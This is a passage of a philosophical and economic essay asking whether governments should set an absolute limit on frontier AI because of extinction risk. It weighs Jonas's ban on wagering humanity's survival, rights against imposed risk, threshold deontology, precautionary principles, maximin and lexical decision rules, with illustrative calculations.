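These are good reasons for a hard limit, but they don't make it absolute. An inalienability rule binds only private parties, and a legislature can change it if the economic benefits seem large enough.

### Three meanings of "priceless"

Someone who says that survival has no price may mean that it has infinite value, that it can't be measured on the same scale as other goods, or that institutions should refuse to trade it, and these claims have different consequences.

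If survival has infinite value, no finite gain can justify even a tiny risk to it. This view would support an absolute threshold, but its ordinary version gives no guidance when every option carries some risk.

Incommensurability may support the opposite conclusion. In their introduction to *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz use the term for cases in which neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. One example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the French resistance and caring for his mother. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for such cases. If two options are equally good, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. If it doesn't, they are incommensurable.

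If a ban on frontier AI and a risky economic boom were incommensurable in this sense, neither would be the better choice, even if the boom were a billion dollars larger. A government would therefore have no decisive reason to choose the ban.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses a narrower definition, under which two goods are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. One can still be better than the other. Someone can therefore think that extinction is worse than any recession without being able to say how many dollars worse. Incommensurability in this sense casts doubt on calculations that convert extinction into dollars, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

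Another philosopher, James Griffin, listed five meanings of incommensurability. They include "trumping", in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another, and "discontinuity", in which enough of one value outweighs any amount of another. An absolute threshold needs a claim like one of these about survival and wealth, not just the claim that they are very different things.

Refusing to let a good be traded is a decision about institutions, and it doesn't require the good to have extraordinary value. Democracies forbid people to sell their votes, even though many citizens don't bother to vote. A government might refuse to sell permits for extinction risk because companies would lobby for low estimates of the risk, or because nobody could correct a price that turned out to be too low. Someone who thinks survival has a finite value could accept both reasons.

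### Limits and prices together

Governments can set a limit without first pricing the harm, as they have in climate policy. They have adopted a target temperature, from which scientists calculate a carbon budget, the amount of carbon that people can still emit. Broome says that the political process behind the target weighed costs against benefits only in the vaguest sense, and he worries that this causes waste. Britain's National Health Service, for example, plans to reach net zero by 2045 without any apparent account of how much health care it will give up to do so. Where there is no agreed value for the harm, he suggests keeping the target and setting a carbon price high enough to meet it.

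A government could also combine a limit on AI with prices for activity below it. It could forbid training runs above a certain size, however much a company offered to pay, and tax or auction the computing power used for smaller ones.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest both caps and taxes. They work in post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They want society to meet several thresholds, none of which can substitute for another, rather than maximise a single quantity. Their proposals include "compute budgets" and limits on data centres' energy use. A tax would allow resource-intensive uses of AI that bring proportionate benefits, whereas a cap would hold total use below a fixed level.

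O'Neill and colleagues argue for caps mainly on environmental grounds. More efficient computing is cheaper, so people may use more of it and cancel out the savings. They also believe that an economy built around growth makes dangerous AI more likely. But a cap on total resources would be a weak safeguard against extinction. One developer could use a large share of the permitted compute on a single dangerous system, and better chips would allow more training with the same energy.

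Leigh defends cost-benefit analysis even though he thinks extinction differs in kind from a war or recession, because nobody is left to recover. He adds up people's utility over time, discounting later years and multiplying each year's utility by a survival term that equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. He accepts that unknown probabilities make expected values hard to use, but he says abandoning the method would remove a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss. He wants governments to ask how each new technology changes the hazard rate, and to invest in "survival capital" such as monitoring systems and scientific safeguards.

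In Leigh's framework, survival still has a price. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, AI doubles it permanently, and people discount the future at 1% a year. Utility would have to be 9% higher every year to make up for the added risk. With the utility function from Jones's example, that would take about 2.2 times as much consumption. If people discount the future at only 0.1% a year, utility would have to be 50% higher. Consumption alone could not achieve this, because in Jones's example it can raise utility by at most 17%.

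## Is it wrong to gamble with humanity's survival whatever the gain?

Deontologists can reject such trades outright because they hold that some choices are wrong even when they would have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts them with consequentialists, who judge choices by their results. One deontological argument that bears on AI is that people have a duty to keep humanity in existence. Another is that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it.

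### Jonas's ban on wagers

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the first argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He was mainly worried about environmental damage and genetic engineering. His rule is that nobody may stake "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" on the outcome of an action (English wording from Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

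Jonas had already argued in a 1973 essay, *Technology and Responsibility*, that people may risk their own lives, but no generation may risk the non-existence of later ones to improve its own life. He thought Achilles had every right to choose a short life of glory over a long and obscure one. An AI developer may likewise accept a 10% chance of death to see superintelligence, but building the system imposes that risk on everyone else.

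Jonas's rule, reproduced in University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, is that someone may stake everything other people have only to avert the greatest evil, never to pursue the greatest good. He didn't forbid every gamble with what belongs to others, because almost everything people do affects someone else's interests. A government could fight a war of survival that might destroy its country, for example, but it couldn't start an equally dangerous war to make the country rich. Jonas thought the rule forbids staking everything on the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have rather than to save it.

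This distinction counts clearly against risking extinction for faster economic growth. It applies less clearly to AI that might cure diseases or prevent some other catastrophe, since supporters could say that they are averting evils too. But Jonas's exception covers only staking other people's interests, such as those of a nation at war. He forbids every "all or nothing" bet with the existence of humanity.

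Jonas also denied that his rule was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal compared advantages, whereas Jonas claimed to state a duty, so he doesn't have to multiply probabilities by infinity. But his rule doesn't tell a government what to do if building AI and banning it both carry some risk of extinction.

### Why should humanity exist?

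Jonas did not base his rule on the rights of future people. He argued that someone who doesn't exist makes no claims and so can't have a right to be born. He also didn't base it on reciprocity between generations, since future people can do nothing for people alive today.

Jonas's model of responsibility was a parent's care for a newborn child, which is owed whether or not the child repays it. But this explains only why people must look after the children they already have, not why there should be any more. Jonas recalled couples who had fled Hitler's Germany saying that nobody should bring children into such a world. He thought this reasoning made humanity's existence depend on how pleasant life was likely to be. For him, the duty to ensure that there are people came first, so the living must secure the conditions that make this possible.

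Because the rule includes the word "essence", it also covers the other kind of existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control. Jonas thought that if future people lost the capacity to take responsibility for their own lives and were happy anyway, their failure to complain would be the worst charge against us. A comfortable world in which AI systems made every important decision could fit his description, so a high standard of living would not excuse the risk of creating such a world.

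The rule has a weak foundation, though. Jonas argued that living nature has purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that beings who can protect this good have a duty to do so. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that Jonas needs a rational metaphysics but fails to establish one. Dinneen cites an endnote where Jonas concedes that his starting point exploits "a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Jonas's argument therefore gives someone who lacks that preference no reason to accept the duty.

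The political scientist Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, tries to defend the rule on different grounds. He describes a doctor treating moderate acne. One drug will relieve it, while another has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the better result, yet the doctor should plainly prescribe the first. Rendall thinks that gambles with civilisation are similar, and that people will do better to rule them out because they will take them too lightly if they calculate afresh each time.

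Many people could accept Rendall's argument without sharing Jonas's view of nature. But the argument justifies the rule by its results, so it supports a hard limit more easily than an absolute one. If evidence showed that allowing a certain kind of AI would turn out better, the argument would favour changing the rule.

### A risk that nobody agreed to

The argument from rights begins with people who are already alive. A patient may accept an operation with a 10% risk of death, but a surgeon who performs it without asking does something seriously wrong, even if the patient recovers and is better off. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that utilitarian theory misses this difference because it treats exposing oneself to a danger as morally the same as exposing someone else to it.

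A developer who risks human extinction imposes that risk on about eight billion people who have not agreed to it. They can't escape it by refusing to use the product, changing jobs or moving abroad.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a risk would have to be before imposing it on people stopped violating their rights. Pointing a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulling the trigger is surely a violation, even if the gun doesn't fire. It is much harder to say the same about imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of death, and there is no obvious cut-off between the two.

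Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. He saw that this would leave everyone else living in fear without compensation. He therefore accepted that a society may prohibit some risky activities, but he thought it should compensate people whom the ban puts at a real disadvantage, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive.

Compensation makes many ordinary risks easier to justify. Endörfer argues that prohibiting activities that greatly benefit society is often indefensible, and that compensating victims is a likely compromise. But the victims of extinction could not be compensated. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair. A risk of extinction would clearly fail this test.

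Developers also have rights. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) sets out principles that protect people from risks others impose on them, while also taking account of the rights of those who impose the risks. Freedom to do research and run a business matters, but it is hard to see how it could include a freedom to endanger everyone's life.

### Could a vote count as consent?

Nobody can ask all eight billion people, so governments might try to consent to the risk on their behalf. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence listed strong public support as one condition for lifting the ban.

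Winning a vote gives a government authority, but not everyone's consent. A majority can legitimately build a motorway that will certainly lead to some deaths, even if the people who live beside it object, but it can't legitimately vote to kill those people. Approving a small, widely shared risk looks more like building the motorway. That comparison weakens as the risk grows and the benefits become more one-sided.

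A national vote also excludes most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave the other 96% without a say. A worldwide vote would still exclude children, who make up nearly a third of humanity.

Parents can consent to treatment on a child's behalf, but only when it serves the child's interests. Someone deciding whether to accept an AI risk for a ten-year-old should likewise ask whether the child gains from taking it now. The child probably has 70 years left and could wait a decade for a safer system, while an 80-year-old voter who hopes for a cure may not be able to wait that long. Adults voting on children's behalf about the speed of AI development would therefore have a conflict of interest.

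Future people's agreement does little to justify a gamble that risks extinction. They may be grateful for the wealth and medicine if it succeeds, but they will never exist if it ends in extinction. Relying on their agreement is therefore like asking only the survivors of Russian roulette whether it was worth playing. Consent is more relevant to a loss of control, since later generations would live with the result and could object to it.

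Consent also limits how absolute the argument from rights can be, because people can waive their rights. If everyone really agreed to a risk, this objection would disappear. Jonas would still object, because he thought humanity had no right to commit suicide, even unanimously.

### When a prohibition gives way

Many people who believe in strict moral rules make an exception for disasters. They think it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two others, but aren't sure it would be wrong to do so to save a city. Even Nozick left open whether rights hold in the face of "catastrophic moral horror".

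Threshold deontology is a theory of this exception. Tyler Cook explains that it allows people to break a moral constraint to prevent consequences worse than a set level. This threshold is unrelated to thresholds in compute or capability. Cook names Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis as critics of the view. A common complaint is that any exact figure seems arbitrary. For example, it is hard to explain why saving 1,000 lives would justify torture but saving 999 would not.

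The benefit needed to override a constraint against killing presumably rises with the harm done. Suppose the constraint yields only if an act saves at least 100 times as many people as it kills, and suppose risks count by expected deaths. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so AI would have to save eight billion people, everyone alive, to justify it. Even a technology that rescued the whole population from otherwise certain death could therefore justify a risk of only about 1%. If the required ratio were 1,000 to one, the limit would be about 0.1%. These ratios are invented, and some deontologists would refuse to treat a risk as a fraction of a death, but the example shows how much stricter this view is than calculations in which a life saved cancels a life lost.

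On the usual definition, only preventing something very bad can override the constraint, so making prosperous people richer can't, however large the gain. T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, used an example to explain why increasing the number of people who benefit may not change this. A technician is trapped in a television station and suffers painful electric shocks, but rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many viewers there were, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what he suffers.

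Growth can also prevent terrible things, such as child deaths from extreme poverty, and the exception could cover these. But it should apply only if there is no safer way to prevent them. Aid, existing vaccines and weaker AI systems are all alternatives.

Threshold deontology is therefore compatible with a threshold that is absolute in the sense that no *economic* benefit can justify crossing it. A government could refuse to lift the limit for any increase in GDP and still be willing to lift it to stop a plague that was about to kill most of humanity. In practice these two kinds of reason are hard to separate, because companies that wanted the limit lifted for profit would have a strong incentive to claim that lifting it would prevent such a disaster.

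### Everyday risks

If imposing risk without consent violates rights, driving to work and lighting a gas stove in a block of flats both seem wrong. Nearly every activity puts other people at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. Hayenhjelm and Wolff (2012) call this the "problem of paralysis" in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*.

Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), examines two replies to the paralysis objection. Defenders of rights can say that a risk violates a right only above a certain level, or they can allow people to infringe rights but require them to pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection looks fatal unless someone can explain where the level should be.

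Another reply is that ordinary risks are part of a fair exchange. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but most people benefit from having roads. Frontier AI doesn't currently fit this description well, because a few companies create the risk and receive a large share of the profits while billions of people bear the danger. But if governments shared the gains widely enough, the system could become fair, and Hansson's test might permit some risk of extinction.

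Contractualists ask whether the people affected by a principle could reasonably reject it, but they disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by what eventually happens to people. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging by outcomes against critics who favor prospects. A small chance of death, whether from AI or air travel, might be a good bargain for everyone when judged by prospects. But if outcomes are what matter, somebody who died in a plane crash has a far stronger complaint against allowing flights than a passenger who saved a few hours has against banning them. Judging by outcomes therefore protects the victims of AI better, but it also seems to prohibit flying, and its defenders have to find a way to avoid that conclusion.

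Rendall answers the paralysis objection by narrowing the rule. Nearly anything could end in disaster by some far-fetched route, but usually there is no more reason to fear acting than to fear not acting. He would apply Jonas's ban only to a small number of dangers whose causal mechanism is well understood, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change. Whether advanced AI belongs on that list depends on the evidence for premise 2, that development past some point endangers humanity. The argument from rights can't supply that evidence. It also applies only above some minimum level of risk, so it can't justify a demand for zero risk.

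### People waiting for a cure

A limit could also lead to deaths, so the choice is no longer between lives and money. People who will die without a new medicine have claims of their own, and Bostrom's calculation of the deaths caused by delay counts them in the same terms as the victims of a catastrophe.

One reply is that a right not to be killed is stronger than a claim to be rescued. A person dying of kidney failure may not take a healthy stranger's kidney, even though the stranger could live with one. Similarly, patients have a strong claim to medical research, but not to research that puts everybody else's life at risk. A patient with a year to live may reasonably volunteer for an experimental drug, but developing a dangerous AI system on her behalf would also endanger her grandchildren.

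This reply is weaker when a government imposes a ban. A state that forbids AI research stops others from rescuing patients, which looks closer to harming them than merely failing to rescue them does. Stopping a rescue can still be right if the rescue endangers others. A police officer may block an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd, even though the delay may kill the patient inside. But the officer needs good evidence that people are in the road, and should let the ambulance through as soon as they have moved.

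The number of deaths also depends on what the limit prevents. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI without building superhuman general-purpose systems. He adds that if some benefits require such systems, humanity can develop them later, once it judges them safe enough. Specialised programs for drug design support the first claim to some degree, but nobody knows how many cures depend on more general systems. The second claim is true of humanity as a whole, but people who die during the delay will miss those benefits.

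Jonas also doubted that abolishing death would be good, because a world where nobody died would have little room for children and the fresh start each of them brings. That may be a reason to hesitate about immortality, but it is no reason to forgo cures for diseases that kill children, such as leukaemia.

### People who may never exist

The last objection is that extinction wrongs only the people it kills. Merely possible people can't have a right to exist, and a person who is never born does not feel deprived.

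Jonas accepted this, so he looked for a duty that didn't correspond to anyone's right. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them young and in pain. Extinction differs in that nobody outlives them. Some other philosophers think this matters because a long future could contain an enormous number of good lives. Others say that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, such as humanity, as well as to create new value.

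These explanations of why survival matters lead to different limits. If it matters because it adds good lives, a technology that made future lives much longer or more numerous could be worth some risk. If it matters because it preserves what already exists, the case for caution is stronger, but still not absolute. G. A. Cohen, who defended this kind of conservatism, allowed that a large enough gain in value could justify losing something precious.

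The two views also disagree about what would count as survival. Mogensen imagines a future with no biological humans but billions of digital minds, originally copied from human brains, who think and feel much as people do now. Many would hesitate to call that extinction. Radically alien descendants are a harder case. Someone who wants to preserve humanity as it is would probably see them as a loss, while someone who cares mainly about good values might welcome them if the changes came about for the right reasons. A ban on "risking humanity's survival" would need to specify which of these outcomes it was meant to prevent.

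Pessimists reject the premise that human extinction would be bad. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, because of the suffering in their lives, and Todd May takes seriously the idea that extinction would be morally good because of what humans do to animals. Derek Parfit leaned towards thinking that the future will be worth having, but said only that our descendants "might" make it very good.

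The case for a limit on AI doesn't depend on proving that humanity has a duty to continue. If everyone alive freely chose to have no children and humanity came to a peaceful end, Jonas would say they had violated a duty, but by the argument from rights, they would have done nothing wrong. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would violate the rights of eight billion living people, so even someone who gives possible people no weight can still oppose it. But to that person extinction is no worse than eight billion deaths, and a technology that could save enough of the living might be worth some risk.

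## Does the precautionary principle require a fixed limit?

The precautionary principle allows governments to act against serious harm before scientists have settled whether it will happen. Treaties usually adopt a weak form, which lets governments consider costs and so can't support an absolute limit. Stronger forms can support a ban on some frontier AI, but most still let governments consider its benefits, and the strictest may forbid the ban as well as the AI.

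### Weak and strong forms

The principle grew partly out of past mistakes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, regulators often ignored possible dangers, such as asbestos, because nobody had proved a causal link to disease. By the time regulators had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

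Principle 15 concerns the environment, but its reasoning applies to AI too. A government that accepts that reasoning can't refuse to regulate AI merely because nobody has proved that AI could cause extinction. But it must still consider whether a measure is cost-effective. If testing models would protect people nearly as well as a ban and cost far less, testing is the better choice under Principle 15. A ban could also stop being cost-effective if the benefits it prevented grew.

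"Cost-effective" can also mean, more narrowly, achieving a given goal as cheaply as possible. A government could then aim to eliminate extinction risk from AI and look for the cheapest way to do it. But Principle 15 wouldn't be its reason for choosing that goal. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) calls the principle a truism because no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before recommending cost-effective action against a serious threat.

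Other versions of the principle demand action. In the risk researcher Terje Aven's formulation, people must either take precautions or not carry out an activity if it could have serious consequences and the science is uncertain. This version drops the condition about cost, but precautions for AI could include security rules or outside testing.

At the Wingspread Conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists called for those who propose a risky activity to bear the burden of proof. Under that rule, an AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before building it, and a forecast of faster economic growth wouldn't be evidence of safety.

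Requiring developers to prove safety comes closest to an absolute threshold, but somebody must decide how much proof is enough. If developers had to show safety with near-certainty, they might never succeed, which would make the ban permanent. With a lower standard, the ban would end once they met it. A government could also consider the benefits of AI when choosing the standard. The Wingspread statement requires decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

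The philosopher Katie Steele (*The precautionary principle*, 2006) thinks the principle is most useful as advice on how to set up a decision. It is a reminder to governments to compare all the feasible options and include outcomes that scientists are unsure about. A government could follow this advice carefully and still decide against a limit.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is a more exact rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities. If building advanced AI could end in extinction, and the worst a ban could do is slow economic growth, maximin favours the ban.

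Maximin is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limited maximin to cases that meet certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

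- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
- The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites puts the median estimate of existential risk at 5% or 10%. These are opinions about something that has never happened, and they may be unreliable enough to meet Gardiner's condition about probability. But campaigners who use such figures to show that the danger is serious can't also claim that nothing is known about its probability. If 10% is a usable estimate, a government can put it into an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

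Whether people care little about further gains depends on what the gains are. In Jones's example with γ = 2, unlimited wealth would raise a typical American's utility only from 6 to 7, so the condition comes close to holding for money. It fails for medicine, since a person with a fatal illness cares a great deal about a cure. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction may well be such an outcome, but supporters of an absolute threshold need to prove that it is.

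Extinction is plainly an unacceptable result, but the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable one. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises this part of Gardiner's view as requiring that the precaution be certain to prevent catastrophe. A ban on AI couldn't offer that certainty if a secret project might build the system anyway. The worst case would then be extinction with or without the ban, so maximin would give no reason to prefer the ban, however much it reduced the risk.

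AI probably poses a plausible enough threat for the precautionary principle to apply. The philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if it is very unlikely. Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, which suggests that such arguments exist, though it doesn't prove that they are right.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any rule, including cost-benefit analysis, would recommend a cheap precaution that was sure to prevent a catastrophe. Agreement about such cases gives a government little guidance when a precaution is expensive and might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases.

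An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin approach. It argues that regulating to prevent a possible catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. That is a good argument for regulating AI early, but the regulation could take the form of licences or safety tests rather than a fixed limit.

Two cautious people may also disagree about which option is cautious. Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, but might also be useless or unnecessary, and would harm animals that drink the water. The worst result of adding it is a dead lake as well as sick animals, so someone using maximin would do nothing. Someone using "minimax regret" would compare each result with the best that another choice would have achieved, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.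 They would add the chemical, because the biggest mistake would be to let a lake die that could have been saved.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak bases precaution on giving extra weight to worse scenarios, even when their probabilities are known. This could justify a stricter limit on AI than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. But unless the worst case gets all the weight, the size of the benefits still matters.

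### Small risks that add up

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) bases its case for precaution on "ruin", a loss from which nobody can recover. A gambler who loses his whole fortune can't win it back, because he has nothing left to bet.

If each round of a gamble carries a probability p of ruin, the probability of ruin at some point in n rounds is

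1 − (1 − p)^n,

since (1 − p)^n is the chance of surviving every round. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% in a century and 63% in a millennium. Over a long enough time it approaches certainty.

Taleb and colleagues point out that someone who accepts a small risk as a one-off has the same reason to accept the next one. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

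This follows only if people keep taking the risk and it doesn't shrink quickly. If they take a 0.1% risk only once, the total risk is 0.1%. If the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and becomes 2% smaller each year, the total never reaches 5%.

The argument therefore depends on how AI development continues. Suppose companies release 20 new frontier models a year, and each carries a one-in-10,000 risk of extinction. The combined risk is about 0.2% a year, or 18% over a century. But training another model of a kind that has already proved safe presumably adds little risk. The argument is strongest against building ever more powerful systems with no plan to stop, and gives much less reason to forbid any particular step.

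The same arithmetic applies to dangers that a ban leaves in place. Suppose that nuclear war and other threats create an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and that building advanced AI carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction but would permanently halve the yearly risk from these other threats. Humanity's chance of surviving a century would be about 90% either way. Its chance of surviving a millennium would be 58% with AI and 37% without it. These numbers are invented, but they show that accumulating risk can be a reason to take a large one-time risk.

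Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts for ever, whereas gains are "necessarily finite". But some gains, such as a cure for cancer, would help every later generation, so by the same reasoning they should be infinite too.

They limit the principle to harms that could spread across the world. They would use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be local, but they would apply the principle to large amounts. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. An AI system that could copy itself over the internet would be more like the crops than like a small amount of nuclear power, because it could also spread.

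However, this test makes restrictions easy to justify. Taleb and colleagues require near-certainty that a technology is safe, and they don't accept a lack of disasters so far as evidence against ruin. That would rule out genetically modified corn, which already made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014. Anyone who thinks farmers were right to grow it needs a test that also depends on how plausible a catastrophe is.

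The argument about scepticism is more persuasive. Unreliable forecasts are a poor reason to dismiss warnings about AI, as people sometimes do, because the danger could be greater than predicted as well as smaller, and humanity couldn't recover from the worst outcome. But unreliable forecasts also make it harder to know what a ban would achieve.

### When precaution is dangerous too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option when both action and inaction are dangerous. For example, giving patients antibiotics before surgery prevents infections but also encourages resistant bacteria. A doctor who had to avoid every serious danger could neither give the drugs nor withhold them. Sunstein thinks people miss this problem because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

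A ban on frontier AI might prevent a system from escaping human control, but it might also prevent the discovery of a treatment for a deadly plague. A rule against creating any serious danger would then count against both the ban and the AI.

Defenders of precaution often reply that it should apply only when there is enough evidence of a threat. This resolves the contradiction if only one of the two dangers meets that standard, but Steel points out that it returns when both do. A principle that covered only threats to humanity's survival would produce fewer conflicts, because losing a cancer treatment isn't such a threat. But a conflict would remain if there were good evidence that humanity might need advanced AI to survive.

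Steel thinks the best reply is proportionality, the idea that the strength of a precaution should match the size of the risk. A risk of extinction could justify severe restrictions, including a ban. But a proportionate limit would have to be relaxed if new evidence showed the danger was smaller than thought, and its defenders would still have to address the harm it caused.

Sunstein proposed narrower principles in *Irreversible and catastrophic* (2006). His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes. Another is that regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities. Both may be true of AI. But people who underestimate the expected harm need to estimate it correctly and still weigh it against the benefits.

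His principle for irreversible harm treats precaution as buying an option. When regulators don't know how large or likely a harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, this could mean tracking advanced chips so that governments could stop large training runs at short notice. Such a system could be worth paying for even if governments never used it, but only up to a certain cost.

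In a later paper, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein names AI as a possible case in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He finds maximin tempting in such cases but warns that it has serious problems.

### Can a precautionary rule be consistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precaution is incoherent as a decision rule. He formalized several versions and proved that they conflict with other reasonable conditions. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extended his proofs to cases where people can't assign probabilities or compare all the values at stake.

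One version of the precautionary principle ranks options only by their chance of catastrophe. Suppose policy A has a 9% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control and a 1% chance of ending in extinction, while policy B reverses these figures. Both have a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, so the rule treats them as equally good. But anyone who thinks extinction is worse should prefer A. A defender of precaution can avoid this result fairly easily by letting other considerations break the tie.

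Peterson's weakest version of the principle is harder to give up. It rules out an option if the option's chance of catastrophe isn't negligible and is sufficiently higher than the alternative's. Peterson showed that this version conflicts with the condition that a better chance of a good outcome can exactly balance some added chance of catastrophe.

Critics objected that such exact trade-offs are impossible when probabilities are unknown or when survival and wealth are incommensurable. Stewart's proof avoids both objections. It requires some judgments that one event is more likely than another, but no numerical probabilities. It also requires only one case in which choosing the clearly more dangerous option is acceptable, even if the two options aren't equally good. Incommensurability can create such a case, because when neither option is better, choosing either may be acceptable.

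The precautionary rule contradicts the trade-off condition because it never allows the clearly more dangerous option, which the trade-off condition allows at least once. Someone who wants an absolute threshold can consistently reject the trade-off condition. The result is more troubling for moderates, who want strong precautions but would accept a little more risk for a large enough benefit.

Stefánsson examines two ways for moderates to allow such trades and finds a problem with each. The first is to ignore small differences in risk. But suppose a regulator ignores any increase below 0.1 percentage points. A developer could then raise the risk from zero to 10% in 200 steps of 0.05 points, with a benefit at each step. The regulator would approve every step but reject the whole change if the developer proposed it at once.

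Moderates could instead ignore any risk below a certain level. If the level were 0.1%, a regulator could approve a hundred separate AI projects that each carried a 0.09% risk of extinction, even though their combined risk would be about 8.6%. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess all projects together, including future ones, which Stefánsson considers impossible in practice.

Stefánsson finds refusing all trade-offs too implausible, and uses AI as an example. He writes that most people support AI research despite warnings about existential risk, because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses. But those benefits may come from specialised systems that pose little danger, and people can support research without having thought carefully about the risk.

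Stewart suggests a rule that combines trade-offs with caution. A government would first keep only the options that are best according to at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. It would then calculate each remaining option's expected value under the estimate least favourable to that option, and choose the option with the highest result.

Suppose credible estimates of the extinction risk from building advanced AI range from 1% to 20%, a ban would be completely safe, and the AI would bring unlimited wealth if it didn't cause extinction. On Jones's scale, building it has an expected value of 6.93 under the lowest risk estimate and 5.6 under the highest, while the ban has a value of 6. Both options pass the first stage, and the ban wins the second. The government would keep the ban as long as at least one credible estimate of the risk was above about 14%.

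This rule can justify a strict ban even when experts disagree widely, but the cut-off would rise if AI could also make people live much longer. The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, so a government first avoids catastrophe and then compares benefits.

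## Can survival be given absolute priority when every choice carries some risk?

Someone who gives survival absolute priority can still make decisions when every option is dangerous, by choosing the option with the lowest risk of extinction and considering other benefits only to break a tie. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have turned this idea into an exact rule. The rule is consistent, but it lets a tiny difference in risk outweigh any benefit, and attempts to soften it create new problems.

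### Two kinds of utility

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, explain how the rule works. It gives each outcome two numbers:

- u₁ is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't.
- u₂ is the outcome's ordinary utility, which covers wealth, health and everything else.

A government first works out the expected value of u₁ for each option and chooses the option with the highest. It compares expected u₂ only if several options tie for the highest expected u₁. This ranking is called "lexical" because it works like a dictionary, where every word that starts with A comes before every word that starts with B, whatever letters follow.

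The expected value of u₁ is the negative of the probability of catastrophe. An option with a 3% chance of catastrophe scores 0.03 × (−1) + 0.97 × 0 = −0.03. The option with the highest score is therefore the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe.

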